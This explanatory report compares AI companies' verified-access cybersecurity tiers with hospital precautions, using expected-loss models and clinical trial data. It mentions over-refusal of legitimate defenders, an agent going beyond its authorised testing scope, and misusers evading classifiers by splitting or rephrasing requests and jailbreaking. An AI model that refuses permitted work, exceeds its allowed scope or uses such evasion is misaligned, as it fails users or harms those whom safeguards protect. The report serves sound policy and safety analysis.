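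An honest applicant can still be turned down for reasons unrelated to its conduct. In October Anthropic listed some factors it weighs, including whether a government could compel the applicant to give up its access, whether someone might divert the capability, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These factors work like the catheter or wound that qualifies a nursing-home resident for enhanced barrier precautions. A firm may get less access, for example, because of where it is based.

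A rejected applicant keeps access to the general models and can reapply after seven days. An applicant for a higher tier who qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier during the review. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### OpenAI's route from Trusted Access to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI started its scheme on 5 February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as requests to steal login details, and used classifiers to watch for suspicious activity. OpenAI warned that these safeguards might affect legitimate developers while it was adjusting the safeguards. The pilot offered verified users less interference from them, and security teams that needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only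 programme. OpenAI still prohibited trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems without authorisation.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by summer many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. OpenAI had introduced a wider security initiative called Daybreak in May, according to The Hacker News (2026), and on 10 August it added two access tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders. This tier gives them general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer layer of screening that blocks some legitimate work. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was also released on 10 August.

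OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of how often a model responds to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model used through Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The gain from Daybreak Blue is tiny because the tier loosens only one of OpenAI's two kinds of guardrail. Classifiers screen requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. Blue removes most of the screening but leaves the trained refusals in place. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without the screening.

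Blue could still be useful despite the 2.0% result, because OpenAI chose requests that the standard model would mostly refuse. Blue is meant for incident response, code review and other defensive work that the outer screening sometimes interrupts, and the test doesn't measure how much of that work Blue restores. The test also counts whether a model responds to a request, not whether the resulting attack works.

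Other tests suggest that much of what Red adds is willingness. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks on one benchmark, and at finding serious new flaws and judging their severity. But it did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports, and on a harder attack-writing benchmark under the standard step limit. Still, GPT-5.6-Cyber is capable enough to justify checking who uses it. OpenAI used it to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges.

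OpenAI controls both tiers through identity checks, monitoring, rules on approved uses and legal attestations. Since 1 September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key. Individuals can apply for Blue directly, but a company must apply through its administrator. Red needs separate approval.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at this threshold could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing, then gave the model to Daybreak organisations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. It kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.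 This approach combines two of the possible readings of the carrier, the model and the user. A test of the model determines whether access needs to be restricted, and checks on users determine who is exempt.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of fears that it could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, every Daybreak Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber has a further requirement. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. If a tester has permission to attack one server, for instance, the model should leave the neighbouring server alone. Vetting the tester can't guarantee this, since an agent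 may go further than an honest user intended.

### The access-control proposal of 2025

Much of this resembles a proposal that predates both companies' current tiers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher or an attacker could ask it in the same words, as with the virologist's question about influenza mutations. A system can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, but the user may have made them up.

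Wybitul therefore suggests that providers refuse such grey-zone requests by default and let users unlock particular subjects by proving something about themselves outside the chat. The system would work in four steps:

1. Experts divide a field into categories by risk. In the example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is low risk, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR are moderate and viral surface proteins are high.
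2. The provider sets a check for each category, such as none for basic knowledge, an identity check for the CRISPR protocols and a biosafety certificate for the surface proteins. Wybitul puts the cost of commercial identity checks at under $2 a user.
3. As the model writes an answer, a classifier decides whether the answer falls into a restricted category.
4. If it does and the user lacks the credential, the system responds according to its confidence. It might refuse a clear case and name the credential needed, but let a borderline answer continue with extra logging and a review before the user sees it.

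The main security benefit is protection against attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. If the provider restricts the small questions too, clever wording no longer helps, and the attacker needs a credential. The drawback is that legitimate users have to verify themselves before asking some questions they could previously ask freely. To estimate how many queries this would affect, Wybitul considers a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, and calculates a share of about 0.85%. For comparison, Wybitul cites one existing set of classifiers that wrongly refuses harmless queries at a rate of about 0.5%.

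The average doesn't show how unevenly the burden falls. A virologist might have to verify for most of her questions, while a novelist or an accountant would never notice the system. This matters less if the virologist can get a credential quickly, but it is a serious problem if her country doesn't issue the certificate she needs. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such cases.

The paper makes the stronger claim that access controls can only improve matters where a provider already refuses, because users who would have been refused gain an option and nobody loses one. This is right about convenience but too generous about safety. Someone with a stolen account or a corrupt employee can now get the answer from the model by showing a certificate, which nobody could do before. Wybitul proposes making the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That may be enough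 for moderate risks, but the remaining minority matters where one success could be catastrophic.

Both companies' practice now matches the proposal in its main features, though that doesn't show that either took them from it. They restrict a dual-use subject by default, relax the limits for verified users and ask for stronger proof as the risk rises. Anthropic also relies on existing credentials, as Wybitul recommended, and grades the work into categories. However, the paper's worked example is biology, while the tiers of the Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak cover cybersecurity.

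The companies' technical designs have diverged further from Wybitul's proposals. Wybitul considered giving users separate models according to their credentials but judged this impractical because a provider might have to maintain dozens. OpenAI does this with its specialised cyber models, which is manageable for a single field. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards around shared models, which is closer to the paper's suggestion of adapting classifiers. The paper's most original idea, to store each kind of dangerous knowledge in a module that the provider can lock, was untested when Wybitul proposed it. The paper also recommends privacy-preserving logs, because the system links real names to sensitive questions, but Anthropic by default keeps members' data and has people review flagged exchanges.

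### Who has to prove what

Hospitals need a reason to add restrictions beyond standard precautions, so only some patients face them. The cyber schemes restrict everyone who asks for certain kinds of help, and users have to give the provider a reason to relax the limits.

The contrast applies only to some subjects. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't have to prove anything, and providers still treat misuse as an exception when they suspend an account. But for exploit writing or malware analysis, Anthropic keeps a user it can't verify restricted, even if that user is harmless, whereas a hospital doesn't isolate a patient who has no symptoms and no test result.

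There is a reasonable case for this reversal. All patients need care, so isolating everyone until they proved themselves safe would harm people who could not avoid it. But most AI users never need a working exploit. If the people who do need one mostly belong to a recognisable profession, a default restriction has almost no effect on the majority, and the minority can gain access with documents they may already have. The argument gets weaker as the restriction covers more. Requiring a credential for all questions about code security would block students and hobbyists who have no profession to point to.

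Access also depends on what a user can prove. The companies can't test for bad intentions the way a hospital swabs a patient for a bacterium, so they ask for things they can check, such as a name, an employer, a record of past work and permission to test a system. These make users easier to trace and give them something to lose. An honest beginner may have none of these, but a dishonest employee of an accredited firm has them all, which is partly why Anthropic keeps monitoring people after approving them.

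Verified users must also prove that nobody else can use their access. A well-qualified security researcher whose password was stolen resembles a carrier without symptoms, since the researcher may not notice an intruder using the account. A background check on the researcher would not reveal this problem. Hardware keys, short-lived API keys and company-controlled devices are meant to protect against it.

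Suppose three penetration testers set up a firm eight months ago. They have certificates but no accreditation and no credited discovery. Under Anthropic's listed criteria, they lack the evidence for Red Team Access because their registration is less than a year old. They can get Defense Access for their own systems, but writing exploits requires the higher tier and working for clients needs another approval. To get the missing evidence, they can wait four months or find and report a flaw that earns them a CVE credit. They face these limits even if nobody suspects them of anything, whereas on a hospital ward the infection-control team would have to say what it suspected before restricting a patient.

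Default restriction also means that organisations have to apply for access before they have an emergency, when they may not know they will ever need it. A nurse can put on a respirator as soon as a patient looks infectious. A company that finds an intruder in its network on a Saturday night can't necessarily wait two days for permission to have malware analysed, and its ordinary account may block the request. Large companies with security departments will probably apply in advance. Small clinics and town water utilities are less likely to have heard of the programme, so the free scans and the products that need no individual approval may matter more to them than the tiers.

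## When is a safeguard for everyone better than a search for dangerous cases?

CDC's *Recommendations for Prevention of HIV Transmission in Health-Care Settings* (1987) justified universal precautions on the ground that a medical history and examination "cannot reliably identify" every patient with HIV or another bloodborne infection. The same reasoning could apply to an AI provider that can't tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. But that inability isn't enough to justify safeguards for everyone, because they also have drawbacks and a poor search for dangerous cases may still be better than none.

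### Carriers nobody had recognised

Kelen, Fritz and colleagues (1988), in *Unrecognized Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection in Emergency Department Patients*, tested blood from 2,302 consecutive adult patients at an inner-city hospital and found HIV in 119 (5.2%). Of these, 27 had known, symptomatic infections when they arrived. The other 92, or 4.0% of the remaining 2,275 patients, had HIV that nobody had recognised.

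Asking about risk factors would not have solved the problem. The clinical team established whether a patient had any in only 29% of cases. Of the 276 patients with an identified risk factor, 13.0% had HIV, compared with 3.1% of the 1,616 whose risk status was unknown. That is about 36 infected patients with an identified risk factor and 50 with unknown status. Staff who took precautions only with the 276 would have missed more than half of these infections and taken precautions with about 240 uninfected people. None of the 102 patients who reported having no risk factors were infected, so a full history was useful, but staff seldom had one.

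Other emergency departments had similar results. *Unsuspected human immunodeficiency virus in critically ill emergency patients* (1987) reported infections in 6 of 203 patients with no history of HIV. All six were bleeding and needed several invasive procedures, so staff handled a lot of their blood without knowing they were infected. *Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection in Emergency Department Patients* (Kelen, DiGiovanna and colleagues) later reported HIV in 6.0% of 2,544 patients at Johns Hopkins. *Seroprevalence of HIV infection among the patients attending various emergency departments* (Devi, Arora and colleagues, 2010) reported it in 23 of 400 patients in India, and 15 of the 23 did not know they had it.

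Hospitals could have tested everyone for HIV instead. The 1987 test was good by the two usual measures. Its sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases that a test flags, was at least 99% in people who had been infected for 12 weeks or more. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases that a test leaves unflagged, was about 99%. With 4% of patients infected, its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, would have been about 80% even before a confirmatory test.

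CDC called the usefulness of adding routine HIV testing to universal precautions "unknown". In an emergency, the result might come too late. The test would also miss some recent infections, because people took 6 to 12 weeks to develop the antibodies it detected. It couldn't detect hepatitis B at all. In earlier guidance, CDC had treated hepatitis B as the "worst case" because it reasoned that measures strong enough to control that virus would also stop HIV. It had never recommended screening all patients for hepatitis B.

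A safeguard for everyone can cost less than a search for dangerous cases and still not be worth the money. In *Preoperative HIV testing*, Lawrence, Gafni and Kroenke (1993) compared universal precautions with routine testing before elective surgery, followed by extra barriers only for patients who tested positive. They assumed that both prevented infection equally well and chose their estimates to favour testing. Testing still cost at least $57 per operation, against at most $36 for universal precautions. Yet they also considered universal precautions very expensive and not cost-effective.

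### The expected loss from each approach

A simple model makes these comparisons explicit. A "case" can be a patient, a request or a user.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a hospital | For an AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of cases that are dangerous | Patients who carry the organism | Requests from people who intend harm |
| H | Average harm from a dangerous case if nobody intervenes | Infections passed on | Damage from the misuse |
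| k | Cost per case of the universal safeguard | Gloves and staff time | Usefulness lost to every user |
| u | Share of harm that the universal safeguard removes | Infections that routine care prevents | Misuse that fails because the model knows less |
| K | Cost of restricting one case | Isolation room, slower care | Blocked answer, delay for an identity check |
| t | Share of harm that a restriction removes from a dangerous case | Infections that isolation prevents | Misuse that the block stops |
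| s, c | Sensitivity and specificity of the search | Accuracy of a test or history | Accuracy of a classifier |

With no precautions, the expected loss per case is pH. A universal safeguard adds its own cost and leaves part of the harm:

k + (1 − u)pH

A targeted restriction costs K for every case that the search flags. Flagged cases include a share s of the dangerous ones and a share 1 − c of the harmless ones. The restriction prevents harm only in the dangerous cases that the search finds, so the expected loss is:

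[ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)]K + (1 − st)pH

Subtracting one from the other gives the answer to this section's question. The universal safeguard is better when

k < [ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)]K + (u − st)pH

To be the better choice, a universal safeguard must cost less than what the provider or hospital would spend on restrictions plus the value of any extra harm the safeguard prevents. If it prevents less harm than the search would, that value is negative and the safeguard has to be cheaper still. The formula leaves out the cost of the search, which decided the result for Lawrence and colleagues. Adding that cost to the targeted side makes the universal safeguard look better.

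Needlestick injuries show why a precaution can be worthwhile against a small risk. In a surveillance project that CDC described in 1987, HIV infected 3 of 351 health workers whose skin had been pierced by an object carrying an infected patient's blood. In the 1988 study, 4.0% of the 2,275 patients not known to have HIV were infected. At the rate CDC found, a needlestick from one of these 2,275 patients had about a 1 in 2,900 chance of causing infection. But HIV was usually fatal at the time, and putting a used needle straight into a rigid container takes seconds.

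### When to restrict a single case

Staff and providers often have to decide about one case after seeing some evidence. Let q be the probability that this case is dangerous. Restricting it costs K and prevents qtH of harm on average, so restriction pays when

q > K / (tH)

This is a version of a standard rule in medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. The threshold depends on the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. Here the net benefit of restricting a dangerous case is tH − K and the harm of restricting a harmless one is K, so their rule gives the same threshold, K/(tH).

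If a universal safeguard is already in place, it has removed a share u of the harm before anyone considers a restriction. The rule becomes

q > K / (t(1 − u)H)

Stronger safeguards for everyone raise the probability of danger needed to justify restricting any one person. That probability doubles if the safeguards remove half the harm and rises tenfold if they remove 90%. The CDC applied the same reasoning when it dropped the separate isolation category for bloodborne infections.

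Pauker and Kassirer also derived two probabilities of disease that determine whether a doctor should test. Below the lower threshold, even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. The doctor should treat without testing if the probability is above the upper threshold. A search is useful only between the two thresholds, where its result can change the decision.

CDC later set an explicit threshold of this kind for HIV screening. In 2006 it recommended testing all patients aged 13 to 64 wherever more than 0.1% had an undiagnosed infection, according to *The Prevalence of Undiagnosed HIV Infection in Those Who Decline HIV Screening*. That threshold is low, but a patient who tests positive can get treatment, whereas a user flagged by a classifier gets only a restriction. A search that requires consent also cannot find cases among people who refuse, and at one Washington hospital about 44%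 of eligible patients declined the test.

### One dangerous request in 10,000

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 AI request in 10,000 is dangerous and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of a million requests, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are harmless. The classifier flags 90 of the dangerous requests and 9,999 of the harmless ones, or 10,089 in all. About 1 in 112 flagged requests is dangerous, a positive predictive value of 0.9%.

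Restriction costs K in each of the 112 cases and prevents harm in only one. It is therefore worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a dangerous case, tH, is more than about 112 times K. Suppose that blocking a request costs the user $10 in lost time, a successful misuse does $10,000 of damage, and a block prevents 90% of that damage. The benefit is then $9,000, or 900 times K, so restriction is worthwhile even though more than 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. If a false alarm instead locks a researcher out for a week at a cost of $2,000, the benefit is only 4.5 times K, and the provider shouldn't restrict access based on this signal.

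The false alarms come mainly from the low share of dangerous requests. If a classifier had the accuracy of the 1987 HIV test, 99% on both measures, only about 1% of its flags would be correct here, compared with 80% in the emergency department. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) analyses the same problem in tools that US courts use to predict violent re-arrest. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a tool flags true cases divided by the rate at which it flags others, or s/(1 − c). When 1% of defendants would be re-arrested for violence, a tool needs a ratio of at least 99 for half its flags to be correct, and current tools achieve about 2 to 6. The classifier in the example has a ratio of 90, but it would need 9,999 to reach the same standard when 1 in 10,000 requests is dangerous.

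Pollanen proves that rescaling a tool's scores can't help if people stay ranked in the same order of risk, so the provider needs new information. CDC described one way to get it in HIV testing. Laboratories ran a second, more specific test on every positive sample, which made the combined result highly predictive even where HIV was rare. If a second AI check had the same accuracy as the first and made independent mistakes, it would also flag 81 of the 90 dangerous requests the first had flagged, but only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. The provider would then restrict just over two requests for each dangerous one among them. However, the mistakes probably wouldn't be fully independent. If one classifier wrongly flags a virologist's honest question, another that reads the same words probably will too, so the second check should look at something else, such as who she works for.

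Pollanen uses 50% as a benchmark because it resembles the legal standard of "more likely than not", and because detention takes away a person's liberty. The expected-loss rule has no fixed benchmark. With the $10 block, a probability of 1 in 900 is enough to justify restricting someone. The main reason to keep restrictions mild is that this lowers K, which lets a provider act on weaker evidence without doing more harm than good.

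The closest published counterpart for AI comes from Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They multiply two ratios to estimate what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Their Value Ratio compares the total harm of misuse with the total value of legitimate use. Their Targetedness Ratio compares how often an intervention catches misuse with how often it catches legitimate use, and how strongly it affects each. In the symbols used here, the product is

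[p / (1 − p)] × [s / (1 − c)] × [tH / K]

and the intervention is worthwhile if this is above 1. For the $10 block it is about 8. The only difference from the expected-loss rule is that the product ignores the cost to the misusers themselves, which few people would count anyway.

The testing thresholds help explain the default restrictions on cybersecurity requests. With the $10 block and this classifier, a flag justifies restriction if more than about 1 request in 81,000 is dangerous. Above about 1 in 92, even a request that the classifier has passed is risky enough to restrict. A provider that blocks exploit writing for all unverified users is acting as if the dangerous share of their exploit requests is above this second threshold. A credential lowers the probability of danger enough to justify an exception.

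### Misusers who adapt

*Universal Precautions*, guidance for dentists, justifies the routine tier by noting that patients may hide an infection or not know they have one. But a patient can't disguise the virus in a blood sample, whereas people who misuse AI can reword a request after seeing what gets blocked.

Anderljung and Hazell compare misusers who know how detection works to drivers who know where the speed cameras are. They note that tax authorities avoid publishing their detection methods for the same reason. An AI provider has a harder time keeping its methods secret, because a misuser can learn something about the rule from each refusal. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, study attackers who split up a harmful task, sometimes mixing in unrelated harmless requests. The researchers expect benchmark results to overestimate real safety,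 since a real adversary can always try something the benchmark doesn't contain.

Sensitivity can be low even when users have little skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that safeguards did not meaningfully impede novices who used language models for dual-use biology tasks. Providers may have meant to allow some of those tasks, so the finding doesn't give a sensitivity for clearly harmful requests, but it does make assuming 90% unwise.

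If adaptation cuts sensitivity from 90% to 30%, the classifier flags 30 of the 100 dangerous requests instead of 90. It still flags the same 9,999 harmless ones, because honest users have not changed their behavior. The provider now restricts about 334 requests for each dangerous one it catches.

The table adds to the example a universal safeguard that costs one cent per request and removes half the harm. In the rows for both measures, the safeguard is assumed to reduce the harm from flagged and unflagged misuse equally.

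| Approach, per million requests | Cost of safeguards | Harm that remains | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Universal safeguard | $10,000 | $500,000 | $510,000 |
| Targeted restriction, s = 0.9 | $100,890 | $190,000 | $290,890 |
| Both, s = 0.9 | $110,890 | $95,000 | $205,890 |
| Targeted restriction, s = 0.3 | $100,290 | $730,000 | $830,290 |
| Both, s = 0.3 | $110,290 | $365,000 | $475,290 |

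If the provider can afford only one measure, the search is better at 90% sensitivity, the universal safeguard is better at 30%, and they break even at about 66%. Using both gives the lowest loss at either sensitivity, but that isn't always true. For example, if the universal safeguard removed 70% of the harm instead of half, adding restrictions at 30% sensitivity would cost $100,290 and prevent only $81,000 of damage, so the provider should drop them.

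The comparison depends on the universal safeguard remaining as effective as before when the classifier becomes less effective. That is plausible for data filtering, but less so for refusal training, which depends on the model recognising a harmful request. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier may also get past the refusals, which would lower both u and s.

The case for a universal safeguard therefore differs between the two fields. In the emergency department, a positive test would usually have been right, but the problems were missed infections, late results and cost. In the AI example, results are instant, but nearly all the alarms are false, and the search misses more cases as people learn to evade it.

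### Where averages mislead

The threshold K/(tH) is only as accurate as the estimate of H, and estimates for biological misuse are very uncertain. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 survey, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified capabilities. For an epidemic of that size, the increase of 1.2 percentage points adds about 1,200 expected deaths a year. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated annual deaths from attacks by lone individuals, and its reviewers reached similar medians, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

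Evidence can narrow the range of risk estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing a laboratory trial's results and one another's forecasts, and their estimates converged. They still had to guess how laboratory skill translates into attacks. They expected the outbreak risk to only double if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement from AI.

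When H is this uncertain, the rule should use its mean rather than its median, because expected loss depends on the mean, and a small chance of enormous harm can dominate it. If a successful misuse has a 90% chance of doing $1,000 of damage and a 10% chance of doing $1 million, the median is $1,000 but the mean is $100,900. With the $10 block, the threshold is 1.1% using the median and 0.011% using the mean. A flag with a positive predictive value of 0.9% would therefore justify a restriction only if the provider uses the mean. Even a large H doesn't justify every restriction, though, because blocking vaccine research may also lead to deaths, which should be counted in K.

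Repeated attempts can help either the misuser or the defender, depending on what happens after a flag. If a flag blocks only one answer, a misuser can rephrase and try again. Ten independent tries against a classifier with 90% sensitivity give a 65% chance that at least one gets through. If a flag closes the account and the misuser needs 20 answers, even a classifier with 30% sensitivity leaves only about a 1 in 1,250 chance of getting them all. The true chance of getting all 20 is higher because real attempts aren't independent, and a jailbreak that works once will probably work again.

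*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models the effect of safeguards as time added to an attacker's work. It focuses on novices who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Expected annual damage is the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the damage from a success and by the average chance of success given how long each attacker is willing to keep trying. Evading classifiers and replacing banned accounts use up some of that time. An attacker who must spend ten extra weeks on these tasks may give up, even if no single safeguard would have stopped him.

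Clymer and colleagues' approach also allows for safeguards that weaken after release. In one simulation, a jailbreak that worked on every request suddenly appeared, and the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit. That would leave the developer time to fix the safeguards or restrict access. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say it is hard to apply where a few requests can cause serious harm.

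False alarms also add up when a provider bans accounts over flagged requests. At 99% specificity, an honest user who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A provider that closed accounts after a single flag would lose most of its regular customers, so it has to wait for a pattern of flags. But counting flags per account is unfair to someone like a virologist, whose ordinary work keeps producing them. Similarly, Pollanen shows that when police watch some groups more closely, harmless members of those groups collect more recorded risk factors, and a tool that counts those factors becomes less precise for the whole group.

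Some harms are too large to trade against inconvenience. In the example, the classifier lets through 10 of every 100 dangerous requests at its best and 70 after misusers adapt. Ten might be acceptable if the misuse is fraud, but not if one success could start a pandemic. Clymer and colleagues instead set a ceiling on expected harm and require the developer to stay under it. If the ceiling means removing 99% of the harm, a search with 90% sensitivity cannot be enough alone, however little inconvenience the restrictions cause. If blocking the requests it catches removes 90% of their harm, the safeguard for everyone would have to remove about 95% of the remaining harm, or nearly 99% once sensitivity had fallen to 30%. Withholding the model from general release, as Anthropic did with its Mythos preview, is that strong, but few safeguards that leave a capability in general use are likely to be.

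### Predictions that evidence can check

The model's value depends on whether its implications hold in practice. Four of them are specific enough to be wrong:

1. In hospital trials, routine precautions should do best against screening and isolation where many carriers are unrecognised and the routine measure is cheap. Isolation should add less on wards whose routine care is already good. A large benefit from isolation on such wards would suggest that the two layers stop different infections, which the model doesn't allow for.
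2. Most requests that a provider flags as serious misuse should turn out to be harmless, even if the classifier did very well in testing. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the world but not in benchmarks. If half the test cases are dangerous, the classifier in the example is right 99% of the time when it flags one, compared with 0.9% in use.
3. After a model's release, sensitivity should fall unless the provider keeps updating its safeguards, while the false-alarm rate among ordinary users stays about the same. If sensitivity holds up without updates, adaptation matters less than the example assumes.
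4. Mild restrictions, such as blocking one topic or asking for an extra check, should be worthwhile on much weaker signals than account closures. A provider that responds to every flag in the same way should either burden too many honest users or leave too many dangerous ones alone.

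## What did hospital trials of universal and targeted precautions find?

Hospitals have compared universal and targeted measures in large randomised trials, mostly in intensive care units (ICUs). Most of these trials concern two bacteria that resist common antibiotics. Methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) lives in the nose and on the skin, and vancomycin-resistant enterococcus (VRE) lives in the gut. Either can cause a serious infection if it gets into the blood or a wound.

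Specialists disagree about how to control them. In a "vertical" programme, staff target one organism. They swab patients on arrival and put carriers under contact precautions. In a "horizontal" programme, staff use measures that work against most organisms, such as hand washing, cleaning and antiseptic bathing, and they use them with every patient.

Supporters of screening argue that hospitals miss most carriers without it. Popovich, Aureden and colleagues (2023) note in *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, the joint guidance of the main US infection-control societies, that the cultures doctors order for ordinary treatment can understate how common MRSA is in a hospital by as much as 85%. Kavanagh, Calderon and Saman (2015), who defend screening in *Viewpoint*, add that MRSA can survive on plastic for more than 51 days, so hand washing alone may not stop it.

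One argument for horizontal measures is that even a perfect MRSA programme would prevent only about one in ten ICU infections in North America. By Popovich and colleagues' figures, *S. aureus* causes about 23% of those infections, and 44% of the *S. aureus* infections involve MRSA.

### Screening and isolation in intensive care

In 2011, Charles Huskins of the Mayo Clinic and colleagues published STAR\*ICU, a trial of the vertical approach in 18 US units. Staff in every unit swabbed patients on admission and then weekly, but only the 10 intervention units received the results. Staff in those units used contact precautions with carriers and wore gloves with everyone else until the admission swab came back negative. The eight control units kept their existing practice.

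The intervention didn't reduce new cases of MRSA or VRE. In an analysis of about 3,500 patients, Melton's *Stricter Barrier Precautions Fail to Lower Incidence of Disease-Resistant Infection* (2011) reports 40.4 new cases per 1,000 patient-days in the intervention units and 35.6 in the control units, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Huskins said in *Active Surveillance, Barrier Precautions Have Little Effect on Bacterial Spread* (Infection Control Today, 2011) that the result surprised his team. Screening had found many unknown carriers, and staff were supposed to use gloves or full contact precautions on 92% of the days that carriers spent in the unit.

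Late culture results are one possible explanation. According to MDedge's *Interventions to Reduce MRSA Have Conflicting Results*, an average of five days passed between a patient's admission and the report of the culture. Many ICU patients have left by then. But staff were already meant to wear gloves with patients who were waiting for a result, so the delay mainly postponed the use of gowns, which limits how much it can explain.

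One study also suggests that faster testing is not enough to reduce infections. *Evaluation of rapid screening and pre-emptive contact isolation* describes a hospital that cut the median wait for an MRSA result from 87 hours to 21 in its surgical ICU and from 106 to 23 in its medical ICU. The surgical unit isolated everyone until the result arrived, so the faster test spared 245 uninfected patients a total of 1,227 days in isolation, but it had no clear effect on MRSA infections.

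Staff also did not always follow the rules. In Huskins's intervention units, they wore gloves for 82% of contacts with patients under contact precautions and gowns for 77%, and they cleaned their hands after 69%. Staff in the control units complied less often. Kavanagh and colleagues blame the failure on the intervention units' lapses and on the delay. Melton, however, reports that the investigators found no tendency for new cases to fall as adherence rose.

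The swabs were another weak point. Khader, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *A Dynamic Transmission Model to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Infection Control Strategies*, reanalysed the trial with a model that allows for wrong test results. They estimated that a swab missed 34% of MRSA carriers and 31% of VRE carriers. If one swab finds 66% of carriers and staff wear gowns for 77% of contacts with those carriers, they wear them for only about half of their contacts with all carriers.

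The reanalysis estimated that the intervention had no effect on MRSA transmission, but the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 75% rise. The trial therefore does not support screening as these units practised it, but it does not rule out a useful effect. It also can't show that isolation is useless, because the control units isolated known carriers.

### Gloves and gowns for every patient

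If staff can't reliably identify carriers, they could treat every patient as one. *Universal glove and gown use and acquisition of antibiotic-resistant bacteria* (2013) reports a trial of this idea by Anthony Harris and colleagues, called Benefits of Universal Glove and Gowning (BUGG). *Compliance with the implementation of an ICU cluster-randomized trial* (2013), by Kett, Morgan and colleagues, describes the design. Twenty ICUs in 15 states swabbed patients for three months, and then 10 of them began to require gloves and gowns for all patient contact. The other 10 used them only for a specific reason, such as a known resistant organism.

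Across 26,180 patients, the rate of acquiring MRSA or VRE fell from 21.4 to 16.9 per 1,000 patient-days in the intervention units and from 19.0 to 16.3 in the control units. The difference between the two declines was not significant. For MRSA alone, the rate fell by 40% in the intervention units and 15% in the control units, according to *Contact precautions for the control of endemic pathogens*. There was no benefit for VRE.

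Harris and colleagues wrote that the MRSA result needed replication. Popovich and colleagues rely on it more heavily, and cite a mathematical model that estimated a 44% reduction in MRSA transmission. That is heavy reliance on a secondary outcome that barely reached significance (P = 0.046) in a trial that did not meet its primary endpoint. Still, the trial measured only the benefit of extending gowns to patients not known to be carriers. Staff wore gowns for known carriers in both groups, so the trial could not measure any benefit of that practice.

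### Removing the organism

Decolonisation, unlike gloves or isolation, aims to get rid of the organism. The usual method is an antibiotic ointment, mupirocin, in the nose for five days and daily washing with cloths soaked in chlorhexidine, an antiseptic. Huang, Septimus and colleagues (2013), in *Targeted versus Universal Decolonization to Prevent ICU Infection*, tested it in the REDUCE MRSA trial, which covered 74,256 patients in 74 ICUs at 43 hospitals over 18 months. They randomly assigned each hospital to one of three strategies.

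The hazard ratios in the table compare the risk during the trial with the risk in the same hospitals during the year before. A ratio of 0.63 means the risk fell by 37%.

| | Screening and isolation | Targeted decolonisation | Universal decolonisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened on admission | Everyone | Everyone | Nobody |
| Decolonised | Nobody | MRSA carriers | Everyone |
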